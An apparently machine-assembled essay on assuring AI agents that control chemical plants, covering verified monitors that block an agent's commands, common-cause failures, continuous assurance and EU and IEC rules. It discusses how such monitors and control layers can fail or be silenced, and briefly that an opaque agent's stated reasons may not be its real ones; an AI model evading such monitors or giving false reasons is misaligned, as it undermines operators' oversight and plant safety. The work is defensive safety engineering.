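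To support 1 in 50 statistically with 95 per cent confidence, a supplier would need 149 comparable monitors, all known to be free of such faults. Nobody can show that so many programs are free of them by watching the programs run. The figure has to come from evidence about the monitor itself: a precise specification, good reasons to think the specification covers the real hazard, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-analysed software, so 1 in 50 is a modest claim by their standards. They also admit that assessors have no experience of estimating such probabilities.

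A short program that closes a tank's inlet valve when the gauge reads 3.55 metres could plausibly meet this standard. An engineer can list most of the ways it might be imperfect, such as a threshold in the wrong units or a difference between the verified program and the one in the PLC. A second language model that reviews the agent's commands could not meet it, because everyone expects such a model to make mistakes sometimes. If a final test reveals even one failure, the channel can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel rather than repair it.

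A monitor that meets its requirement can still do the wrong thing if its designers chose the wrong condition for it to watch. In 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. Exactly as required, the monitor had treated a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as evidence of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. On a reactor, a monitor that treats a very fast temperature rise as a sensor fault could make the same mistake during a runaway reaction.

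### The agent and its monitor as a pair

An agent that runs a plant acts continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby's version for monitored systems fits it better. The rate of dangerous failures is at most

*M* + *F* × *p*B,

where *F* is the rate at which the complex channel goes wrong, *p*B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures in anything the two share, such as a sensor.

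The reactor's safety case allows 0.1 dangerous excursions a year. If the monitor has a 1 in 50 chance of being imperfect and *M* is negligible, the agent may issue up to five dangerous commands a year, because 5 × 1/50 = 0.1. One year with at most one dangerous command would support the limit of five a year at 95 per cent confidence, whereas testing the agent alone would take 30 years.

The best argument for combining the sources is that each supplies something the others cannot. Testing gives the rate of dangerous commands, formal verification supports most of the 1 in 50 figure, and the monitor blocks commands. The forensic record shows how many were blocked. Engineers then have to decide, usually with a simulator, which of the blocked commands would have caused an excursion.

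The saving is smaller if the monitor is part of an ordinary control system, because the tenfold limit in IEC 61511 still applies. The agent may then issue only one dangerous command a year, and supporting that claim would take three years without any. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for combining claims from later work by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An owner who is 95 per cent confident in the figure of five commands a year and 90 per cent confident in the 1 in 50 can therefore guarantee only 85 per cent confidence in the result.

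The 1 in 50 is the chance that the monitor has a fault, not the share of dangerous commands that get through. Most probably the monitor is perfect and none ever will, but if it has a fault, many might. If a hundred plants buy the same monitor, they all have the fault or none of them does.

### Common causes

Reliability engineers usually describe shared failures with a number called the beta factor, *β*, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its partner. If each of two safeguards fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability of about

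*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

For two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, with 5 per cent of failures shared, the first term is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 and the second is 0.0095² ≈ 0.00009. The total is about 6 in 10,000, six times the figure for independent safeguards. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would nearly eliminate the second term but leave the 5 in 10,000 from shared failures.

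Five per cent may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend values from 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 in the industry handbook. For process transmitters, which measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, they recommend 15 per cent instead of 6. At 15 per cent, the two safeguards would fail together about 16 times in 10,000.

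These values are for components of the same type, so an analyst should not apply them directly to a relief valve and an electronic trip, which have less in common. They also varied a lot between sites, with some installations having no shared failures in a given equipment group and others having far more than the average. An owner with records from the plant should therefore prefer them to a published value.

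For a plant with a learned agent, four shared causes deserve particular attention.

If the agent and its monitor share a gauge, both get the same wrong reading when it sticks, as the gauge at Buncefield did. This failure should be counted in *M*, and no proof about the monitor's program makes it less likely.

The same hazard analysis usually determines the agent's limits, the monitor's threshold and the size of the relief valve. If the analysis omits a side reaction, all three may be wrong.

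One supplier may provide the agent, the monitor and the tests, and update them all on the same day. Even separate products can contain the same communications library or rely on the same remote-access service.

**AI tools.** An engineer may ask one coding agent to write both the controller and its monitor. The gripper program and its properties shared a mistake because one model had written both. Companies that wanted two independent versions of a program used to give the job to separate teams. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that generating the versions with language models removes this separation. Engineers can instead vary the model, the programming language and the prompt, but none of these changes corrects a mistake in the requirements that every version follows.

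*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that combining versions may still reduce errors by a useful amount when their failures are correlated, though not by as much as if they failed independently. The reactor's owner could therefore accept AI-written code for both parts but refuse to multiply their failure probabilities, since that would assume independence. It would be safer for a process engineer to derive the monitor's limit from the hazard analysis without seeing the agent's code.

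Designers sometimes create a common cause of failure while trying to prevent false alarms. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfers between tanks, and the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but another computer ignored that warning unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably done to prevent false alarms. A plant owner who silences a monitor whenever the agent reports that it is healthy would make the monitor depend on the agent in the same way.

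### Two arguments for one claim

The other way to combine evidence is to support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs. One leg might be a long test without a failure, and the other a proof that the program meets its specification. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled this case for a safety system that must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

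The proof needs a correct specification, and the test needs a correct oracle, which is whatever decides if the system passed each test. People who misunderstand the hazard may get both wrong. Suppose the reactor vessel is safe only up to 10 bar but the engineers believe the limit is 12. They will prove that the program acts at 12 bar, and their tests will record a pass whenever the pressure stays below 12.

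In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, either leg alone leaves a 12 per cent doubt about the claim. Using both legs reduces the doubt to 4.5 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent if the legs were independent and their doubts could be multiplied.

Another of their examples shows how much the shared doubt matters. It combines a successful proof, 4,602 tests without a failure, and an expert's estimate that the specification has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. With the same evidence, the remaining doubt is about 0.02 per cent if the test oracle would still be right when the specification was wrong, but 9.8 per cent if the two would always be wrong together. Having someone outside the project decide what counts as a pass could therefore be worth more than thousands of extra tests.

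A second leg can reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an expert starts with 80 per cent confidence in the claim, and 10,006 tests without a failure raise it to 99.96 per cent. The engineers then add a successful proof, and confidence falls to 96.7 per cent. The expert thinks that few programs are perfect, and so expects a proof against a correct specification to succeed only rarely. The model also assumes that a proof against an incorrect specification always succeeds. A successful proof therefore makes the expert doubt the specification. That doubt extends to the oracle used to judge the test results, which weakens the evidence from the tests.

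Littlewood and Wright chose assumptions that keep the mathematics manageable, and they found this example by a numerical search. They take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. But engineers will recognise the situation. If a requirement is surprisingly easy to prove, somebody should check that it was written as intended.

### Evidence for each number in the reactor's case

The reactor's calculation was 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 fatal bursts a year. We can say what supports each number and where that support runs out. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to keep an important role in such cases, because certainty about a safety claim is rarely possible. The last column of this table shows where expert judgement enters the calculation.

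| Number | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent causes at most 0.1 dangerous excursions a year | A year's count of dangerous commands, a proof of the monitor's logic, simulated upsets | The 1 in 50, and whether the year included the hardest conditions |
| The relief valve fails at most 1 time in 100 | Workshop tests of many similar valves, audits of the block valves beside them | Whether the valve can cope with the fastest pressure rise the agent could cause |
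| The alarm response fails at most 1 time in 10 | At least 29 operator drills without a failure | Whether a drill resembles a night shift after months in which the agent did the work |
| The safety function fails at most 1 time in 10 | A proof of its logic, tests of the whole chain from sensor to valve | Whether its pressure limit is right |
| No single cause defeats all three layers | Wiring drawings, access permissions, common-cause analysis | Nearly all of it |

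The first four rows mix measurement with judgement, but the last has almost no measurements behind it, and it can dominate the result. Together the three layers fail 1 time in 10,000 if they are independent. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance per demand that one cause defeats all of them, perhaps because the agent can produce a reaction that nobody designed them for. The accident frequency becomes

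0.1 × (0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.00011 a year,

which is 11 times the target. Even with Littlewood and Rushby's cautious 1 in 100,000, the result is 0.000011, slightly above the target, and the owner would have to improve one of the layers to make up the difference.

The rows are also not independent. The first number now relies on a monitor, and the fourth relies on a safety function that responds to the same rise in pressure. If the monitor and the safety function share a pressure transmitter, the owner has counted that transmitter twice.

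Gathering more evidence about the agent is therefore often not worth the effort. Halving the agent's excursion rate halves the accident frequency, but removing a shared cause of failure, for example by giving the safety function its own sensor or taking away the agent's access to alarm limits, might reduce it tenfold.

### What ends the case

A safety case describes one agent on one plant at one time. Four kinds of change can make it out of date, and they affect different parts of it.

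After a model update, the year's count of dangerous commands no longer applies, because it was measured on the old version. The monitor's figure of 1 in 50 still applies. So do the figures for the relief valve and the safety function, provided that the new version cannot cause a faster upset than the old one. But these figures are not enough on their own. If the new version issued a dangerous command every week, the bound would be 52 × 1/50, or about one excursion a year, which is ten times the allowance.

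A **plant modification** can do more damage to the case, even though the agent stays the same. In the tank example, the monitor closes the inlet when the gauge reads 3.55 metres, to keep the level below 4.00 metres. If a new pump raises the fastest filling rate from 0.02 to 0.03 metres a second, the level can rise another 0.60 metres before the valve has closed. With the gauge error of 0.05 metres, the level could reach 4.20 metres. The proof of the monitor's program is still valid, but the threshold should now be 3.35 metres. The new pump would also invalidate the simulator and perhaps the sizing of a relief valve, so several rows of the table could need reassessment.

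**Drift** occurs without any single event that would prompt someone to review the case. Valves slow down, heat exchangers foul and operators lose practice. The software and data the agent relies on also change. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) studied office agents that employees build for themselves. They found that an agent can deteriorate without anyone touching it, because a permission expires, a data source goes out of date or another program changes the format of its replies. The agent often keeps producing output when this happens. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, nobody could answer when someone asked how people would find out if such an agent stopped working correctly and who would be told.

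A failure rate of 1 in 100 describes accidental faults, not a deliberate intrusion by an attacker who can wait until a safeguard is out for maintenance. An intruder with enough access might also change the agent, the alarm limits and the stored measurements together, making the intrusion a common cause of failure for nearly everything connected to the network. The threat is growing. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight attack scenarios on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen.

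If an intruder could raise the reactor's pressure and disable both the alarm and the safety function, only the relief valve would be left. One such intrusion a century would give 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 fatal bursts a year, ten times the target. Meeting the target would require fewer than one intrusion in 1,000 years, and no owner can produce evidence for that. A more realistic approach is to keep at least one strong layer, such as a hard-wired trip, where no intruder can reach it over the network.

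After a suspected intrusion, the earlier evidence still holds for the system engineers tested, but they can no longer be sure they are running that system. Before the agent gets its authority back, they need to compare the model, PLC programs, limits and bypasses with trusted copies kept elsewhere. Records sent off site before the intrusion are still usable as evidence and may show when any changes began.

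### Renewing the case

Continuous assurance is meant to keep a safety case current by linking each claim to what it depends on and checking those dependencies repeatedly. Abeywickrama and colleagues divide it into three phases.

At design time, engineers verify the system and label the claims in the safety case. A label may state an assumption that software should monitor, or estimate the cost of producing the evidence again. During operation, some monitors check the assumptions and others track a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails or the score drops below a threshold, for example 0.95, the claim reopens. After an update or a persistent alert, an impact analysis classifies claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers then decide whether each affected claim needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, starting with the claims that matter most for safety or cost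 least to renew.

The case study is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the motors. It slows the robot at one radiation level, halts it at a higher one, and ignores operators' movement commands in both modes. One verification tool confirmed that the wrapper cannot get stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way. A second tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the robot's chance of entering a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the requirements given to PRISM, a plug-in reruns the analysis and rewrites the matching part of the safety case.

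The automatic link is useful because people make mistakes when they copy results by hand, but it covers only PRISM. Engineers still have to connect the other tool's results and add the labels by hand, and the operating and update phases are still only planned. The robot is also an easier case than a reactor, because it can stop and wait for someone to retrieve it.

Automatic renewal can also preserve a mistake. One requirement in the study is described as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode, but the printed formula requires that the robot eventually encounter warning-level radiation while in that mode. A mission that met no radiation would violate it. Rerunning the analysis after every change would not reveal the mismatch; somebody has to find it by reading the formula.

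Levy and Berger's approach is simpler. They list everything an agent depends on and write a "readiness contract", a set of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after each relevant change. They separate confirmed faults from conditions that nobody can verify, and they do not treat an unverified condition as satisfied. For agents in regular operational use, a failed check can restrict the agent until somebody fixes the problem. Their prototype gave the expected answer in all six scenarios they wrote for it, which is too few to estimate how many faults it would miss. The prototype is itself a language-model agent, and they acknowledge that the same unnoticed changes can affect it as affect the agents it checks. On a plant, ordinary software could make most of these checks, such as checking the model's hash or a valve's closing time.

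Zheng and colleagues add that each source should be used to correct the others between updates. A failure in testing can reveal a missing assumption in a proof, and a proved limit can help testers decide where to concentrate. They propose keeping specifications and interface descriptions under version control alongside the model, so that engineers can tell which evidence belongs to which version.

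For the reactor, a reopened claim should immediately change the agent's authority in a way the owner has decided in advance. If the model's hash changes, for example, the agent could go back to only giving advice. Without such a rule, the software would report that the safety case had lapsed while the agent continued to run the plant.

The supplier may then update the agent only as often as the owner can renew the evidence. With a monitor that justifies the 1 in 50, the owner needs only one reactor-year of operation, which ten reactors accumulate in about five weeks instead of three years. Those weeks may not include a start-up, a hot summer or a change of feed, so the agent's authority should stay narrow in those conditions until the new version has operated in them.

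## What do regulators and standards bodies accept?

A safety case that satisfies a plant's owner may also have to satisfy an independent safety assessor, who works from technical standards. In the European Union, the supplier must also comply with product law. The standards and the law were both changing in 2026, and both require far more evidence for an AI system that protects people than for one that runs the process.

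### Three uses of AI

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three ways to use AI around safety equipment.

| Use | Example on the reactor | What an assessor has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A learned model decides when to stop the feed | The model acts nearly every time the reactor needs it |
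| Controlling equipment that non-AI safety functions protect | The agent sets the temperature, and a hard-wired trip stops the feed | The trip works whatever the agent does |
| Designing safety functions | A coding agent writes the trip's program | The finished program is correct |

An agent backed by a conventional trip fits existing standards best, because the assessor can judge the trip in the usual way. A learned model inside the safety function is much harder to assess. ISO/IEC noted in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and that some explicitly prohibited it. Under those standards, engineers specify what a function must do and then check the software against that specification. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so there may be no complete specification to check it against.

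TR 5469 does not rule out such models. If engineers understand the science linking a model's inputs to its outputs, the model may be transparent and complete enough for them to show that it meets safety requirements. A model that estimates a pure liquid's boiling point from its pressure might qualify. Compliance is hard to show when the science is incomplete, or when the model keeps learning in service and drifts from the behaviour engineers tested. For systems that cannot comply directly, the report describes a procedure in which developers choose the properties the system must have, such as resilience to malicious inputs, and derive acceptance criteria from them. The report is advisory, so nobody can certify an agent against it.

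The successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes a Part 1 that covers all three uses. Developers are to apply it together with the existing functional safety standards, so evidence about the AI will not replace the evidence those standards require. According to the British standards body BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when an ISO/IEC vote on it closed on 11 April 2026.

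### The new edition of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard from which the process industries' IEC 61511 derives. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

The catalogue summary of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) says that Part 1 clarifies the position of AI as a class of software technology. But it limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. The two clauses it names are about human factors and security. A supplier who wants to use a learned model in a safety trip is therefore unlikely to find a list of accepted tests there.

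For software in general, the standard requires evidence from the whole development process. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 covers written safety requirements, architecture, tests of each module and of the assembled system, control of modifications, and a final functional safety assessment. The new edition adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and clarifies those on formal methods. A short program that closes a valve can meet all of these requirements, and a proof like those from CERN would be useful evidence for it.

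A new annex covers the tools engineers use to develop safety software. A coding agent that writes the program for a trip would presumably be such a tool. The engineers would then have to justify their confidence in the agent, or check its output so thoroughly that its mistakes do not matter.

### EU law on machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. It covers equipment such as compressors, robots and production lines. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the component is built into a machine and not sold separately, the assessment covers only that component.

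The definitions at the start of the regulation's safety requirements do not include "self-evolving". A safety component that keeps learning in service clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that finished learning before sale does. A supplier should settle this with a notified body before designing the product.

Engineers can enforce several of the safety requirements on opaque agents by setting fixed limits outside the model. Under these requirements, an autonomous machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct it. The machine must also not change its own settings in ways that could be dangerous, even while it is learning.

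The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk duties on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months before then, manufacturers may have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

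The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, suppliers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They do not have to reflect the Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, so the new machinery rules need not require a plant's owner to monitor an agent or keep its logs, although the owner is the one who sees how it behaves every day.

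### When is an optimiser a safety component?

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether most industrial AI is high-risk. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The supplier decides the intended purpose. Systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

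Suppose an agent adjusts the reactor's temperature to save steam. Without the relief valve, the alarm response and the safety function, the agent's mistakes would burst the vessel about once in ten years. Its supplier can truthfully call it an optimiser, and might add that its failure endangers nobody because those layers will almost always prevent an injury.

The definition does not specify whether to assume that other safeguards work when judging a failure, or how probable harm must be for a failure to count as endangering people. If the safeguards are assumed to work, nearly every agent backed by a reliable trip falls outside the high-risk duties. It would be safer to ignore the safeguards at this stage, as hazard analysts do when they first estimate what a failure could cause. Even then, a component of a product is high-risk only if the product itself must undergo an independent assessment.

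### Critical infrastructure and its logs

The AI Act will still apply directly to safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, from 2 December 2027. An agent that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks would probably be covered, because an overdose could harm people, but one that schedules the pumps to save electricity might not be. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document its design, and ensure that people can oversee it and that it logs events automatically.

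Chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. Their AI safety components can still be high-risk as parts of other regulated products, such as pressure equipment, but the high-risk duties for those components begin only on 2 August 2028.

According to the European Union's list of specialities for notified bodies, which are independent assessors, biometric systems are currently the only listed high-risk use that can involve a notified body. The supplier of an AI system that protects a city's gas network can therefore assess its own product, but a self-evolving safety component on a packaging machine needs an independent assessment.

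Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, as are later copies of the same model. The rule does not specify whether retraining counts as a design change. A supplier could sell an agent in November 2027, retrain it every six months and argue that it is still exempt, even though each new version makes much of the test evidence out of date. Systems intended for public authorities, perhaps including a municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

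EU law sets three separate periods for keeping records.

| Rule | What the record must contain | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, control systems in general | Data on interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
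| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events logged during operation | At least six months, for the supplier and the user, where they control the logs |

These records can help investigators after an accident, but they are poorly suited to measuring how often an agent fails. An agent that causes 0.1 dangerous excursions a year has only about a 5 per cent chance of causing one in any six months. If the owner deletes logs older than that, the remaining records will rarely include an earlier excursion to compare with the latest.

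The logging rules also do not require anyone to keep a copy of the model, which investigators would need to replay an accident. Under the Machinery Regulation, both records exist only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. An owner who wants to use them to study near misses should secure the right to do so in the purchase contract.

### Advice from cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies published voluntary guidance with four principles: understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the particular industrial use, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

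The agencies say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because the models may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent data that misleads an operator. Even for AI that only runs the process, the agencies advise owners to limit its active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. The agents at Yokkaichi and Fadhili act without approval of each step, so even with conventional safeguards they have more autonomy than the agencies would normally recommend.

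Having an operator supervise the agent is not a strong safeguard either. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. An owner who claims that an operator will catch the agent's mistakes therefore needs evidence from drills, as for any other alarm response.

Other parts of the guidance are easier to follow. Owners should set thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system, and test that system too. They should log the agent's commands under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's. They can also require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI may take inappropriate action, and to let the owner disable AI features. CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly cover office and business computing,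 and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

### The nuclear limit

British nuclear guidance can hold an owner to a weaker claim than the test results support. A million independent simulated demands without a failure would support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure per demand is no more than 3 in a million. Under the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited, the owner could claim only 1 in 10,000, even for conventional software.

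Extra testing cannot overcome a regulator's limit on the reliability claimed for software. A plant that needs greater reliability must add a different kind of safeguard, as Sizewell B did with its hard-wired secondary system. An opaque model gives an assessor less to inspect than conventional software does, so a nuclear regulator seems unlikely to allow a stronger claim for one.

### Requirements that current methods cannot meet

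The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machinery, where relevant, to tell operators what it is going to do and why. Software can display the next command before it takes effect, but nobody can yet guarantee that an opaque agent's stated reason is the real one. The regulation also requires a record of safety-related decisions, and any reasons the agent gives there can't be guaranteed either.

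The regulation also requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. Neither testing nor formal verification can yet show that a large learned model meets this requirement. A supplier is more likely to comply if fixed limits and an independent trip keep the agent's errors from becoming dangerous.

Manufacturers must also assess the foreseeable hazards of the ways a machine is intended to evolve. They can limit what a self-evolving controller may change, but if the controller is opaque, they cannot predict everything it will learn within those limits.

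When the state of the art cannot achieve an objective, the law requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. This keeps the regulation from becoming a ban on learned models, but someone must still decide what is close enough. For a self-evolving safety component, the notified body will often decide, and two bodies could disagree about the same product.

### Risks that the rules leave out

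If a supplier classifies its agent as an optimiser, the agent could trigger the reactor's safety function ten times as often without breaching any of the high-risk duties. The owner would still have to allow for the extra demands under IEC 61511, but none of the AI rules described here would require anyone to report them to a regulator or warn other plants that use the same agent.

The rules also barely cover single faults that affect many sites. The Machinery Regulation covers interactions between machines that work together as a unit, and Part 2 of the new IEC 61508 will include requirements on common-cause failures in safety equipment, according to IEC. Neither covers a hundred separate plants whose agents all receive the same faulty update. Each plant could have a sound safety case, and they could still all have upsets in the same week, when the supplier's engineers and the emergency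 services would be least able to help everyone.

The EU can add products to the list of machinery that needs an independent assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, says that the Commission will consider past harm, known safety defects, accidents and serious close calls, and at least four years of data on injuries. Until an optimising agent has hurt somebody, the Commission may have little evidence that such agents belong on the list, unless vendors start to publish figures on trips and operator takeovers.
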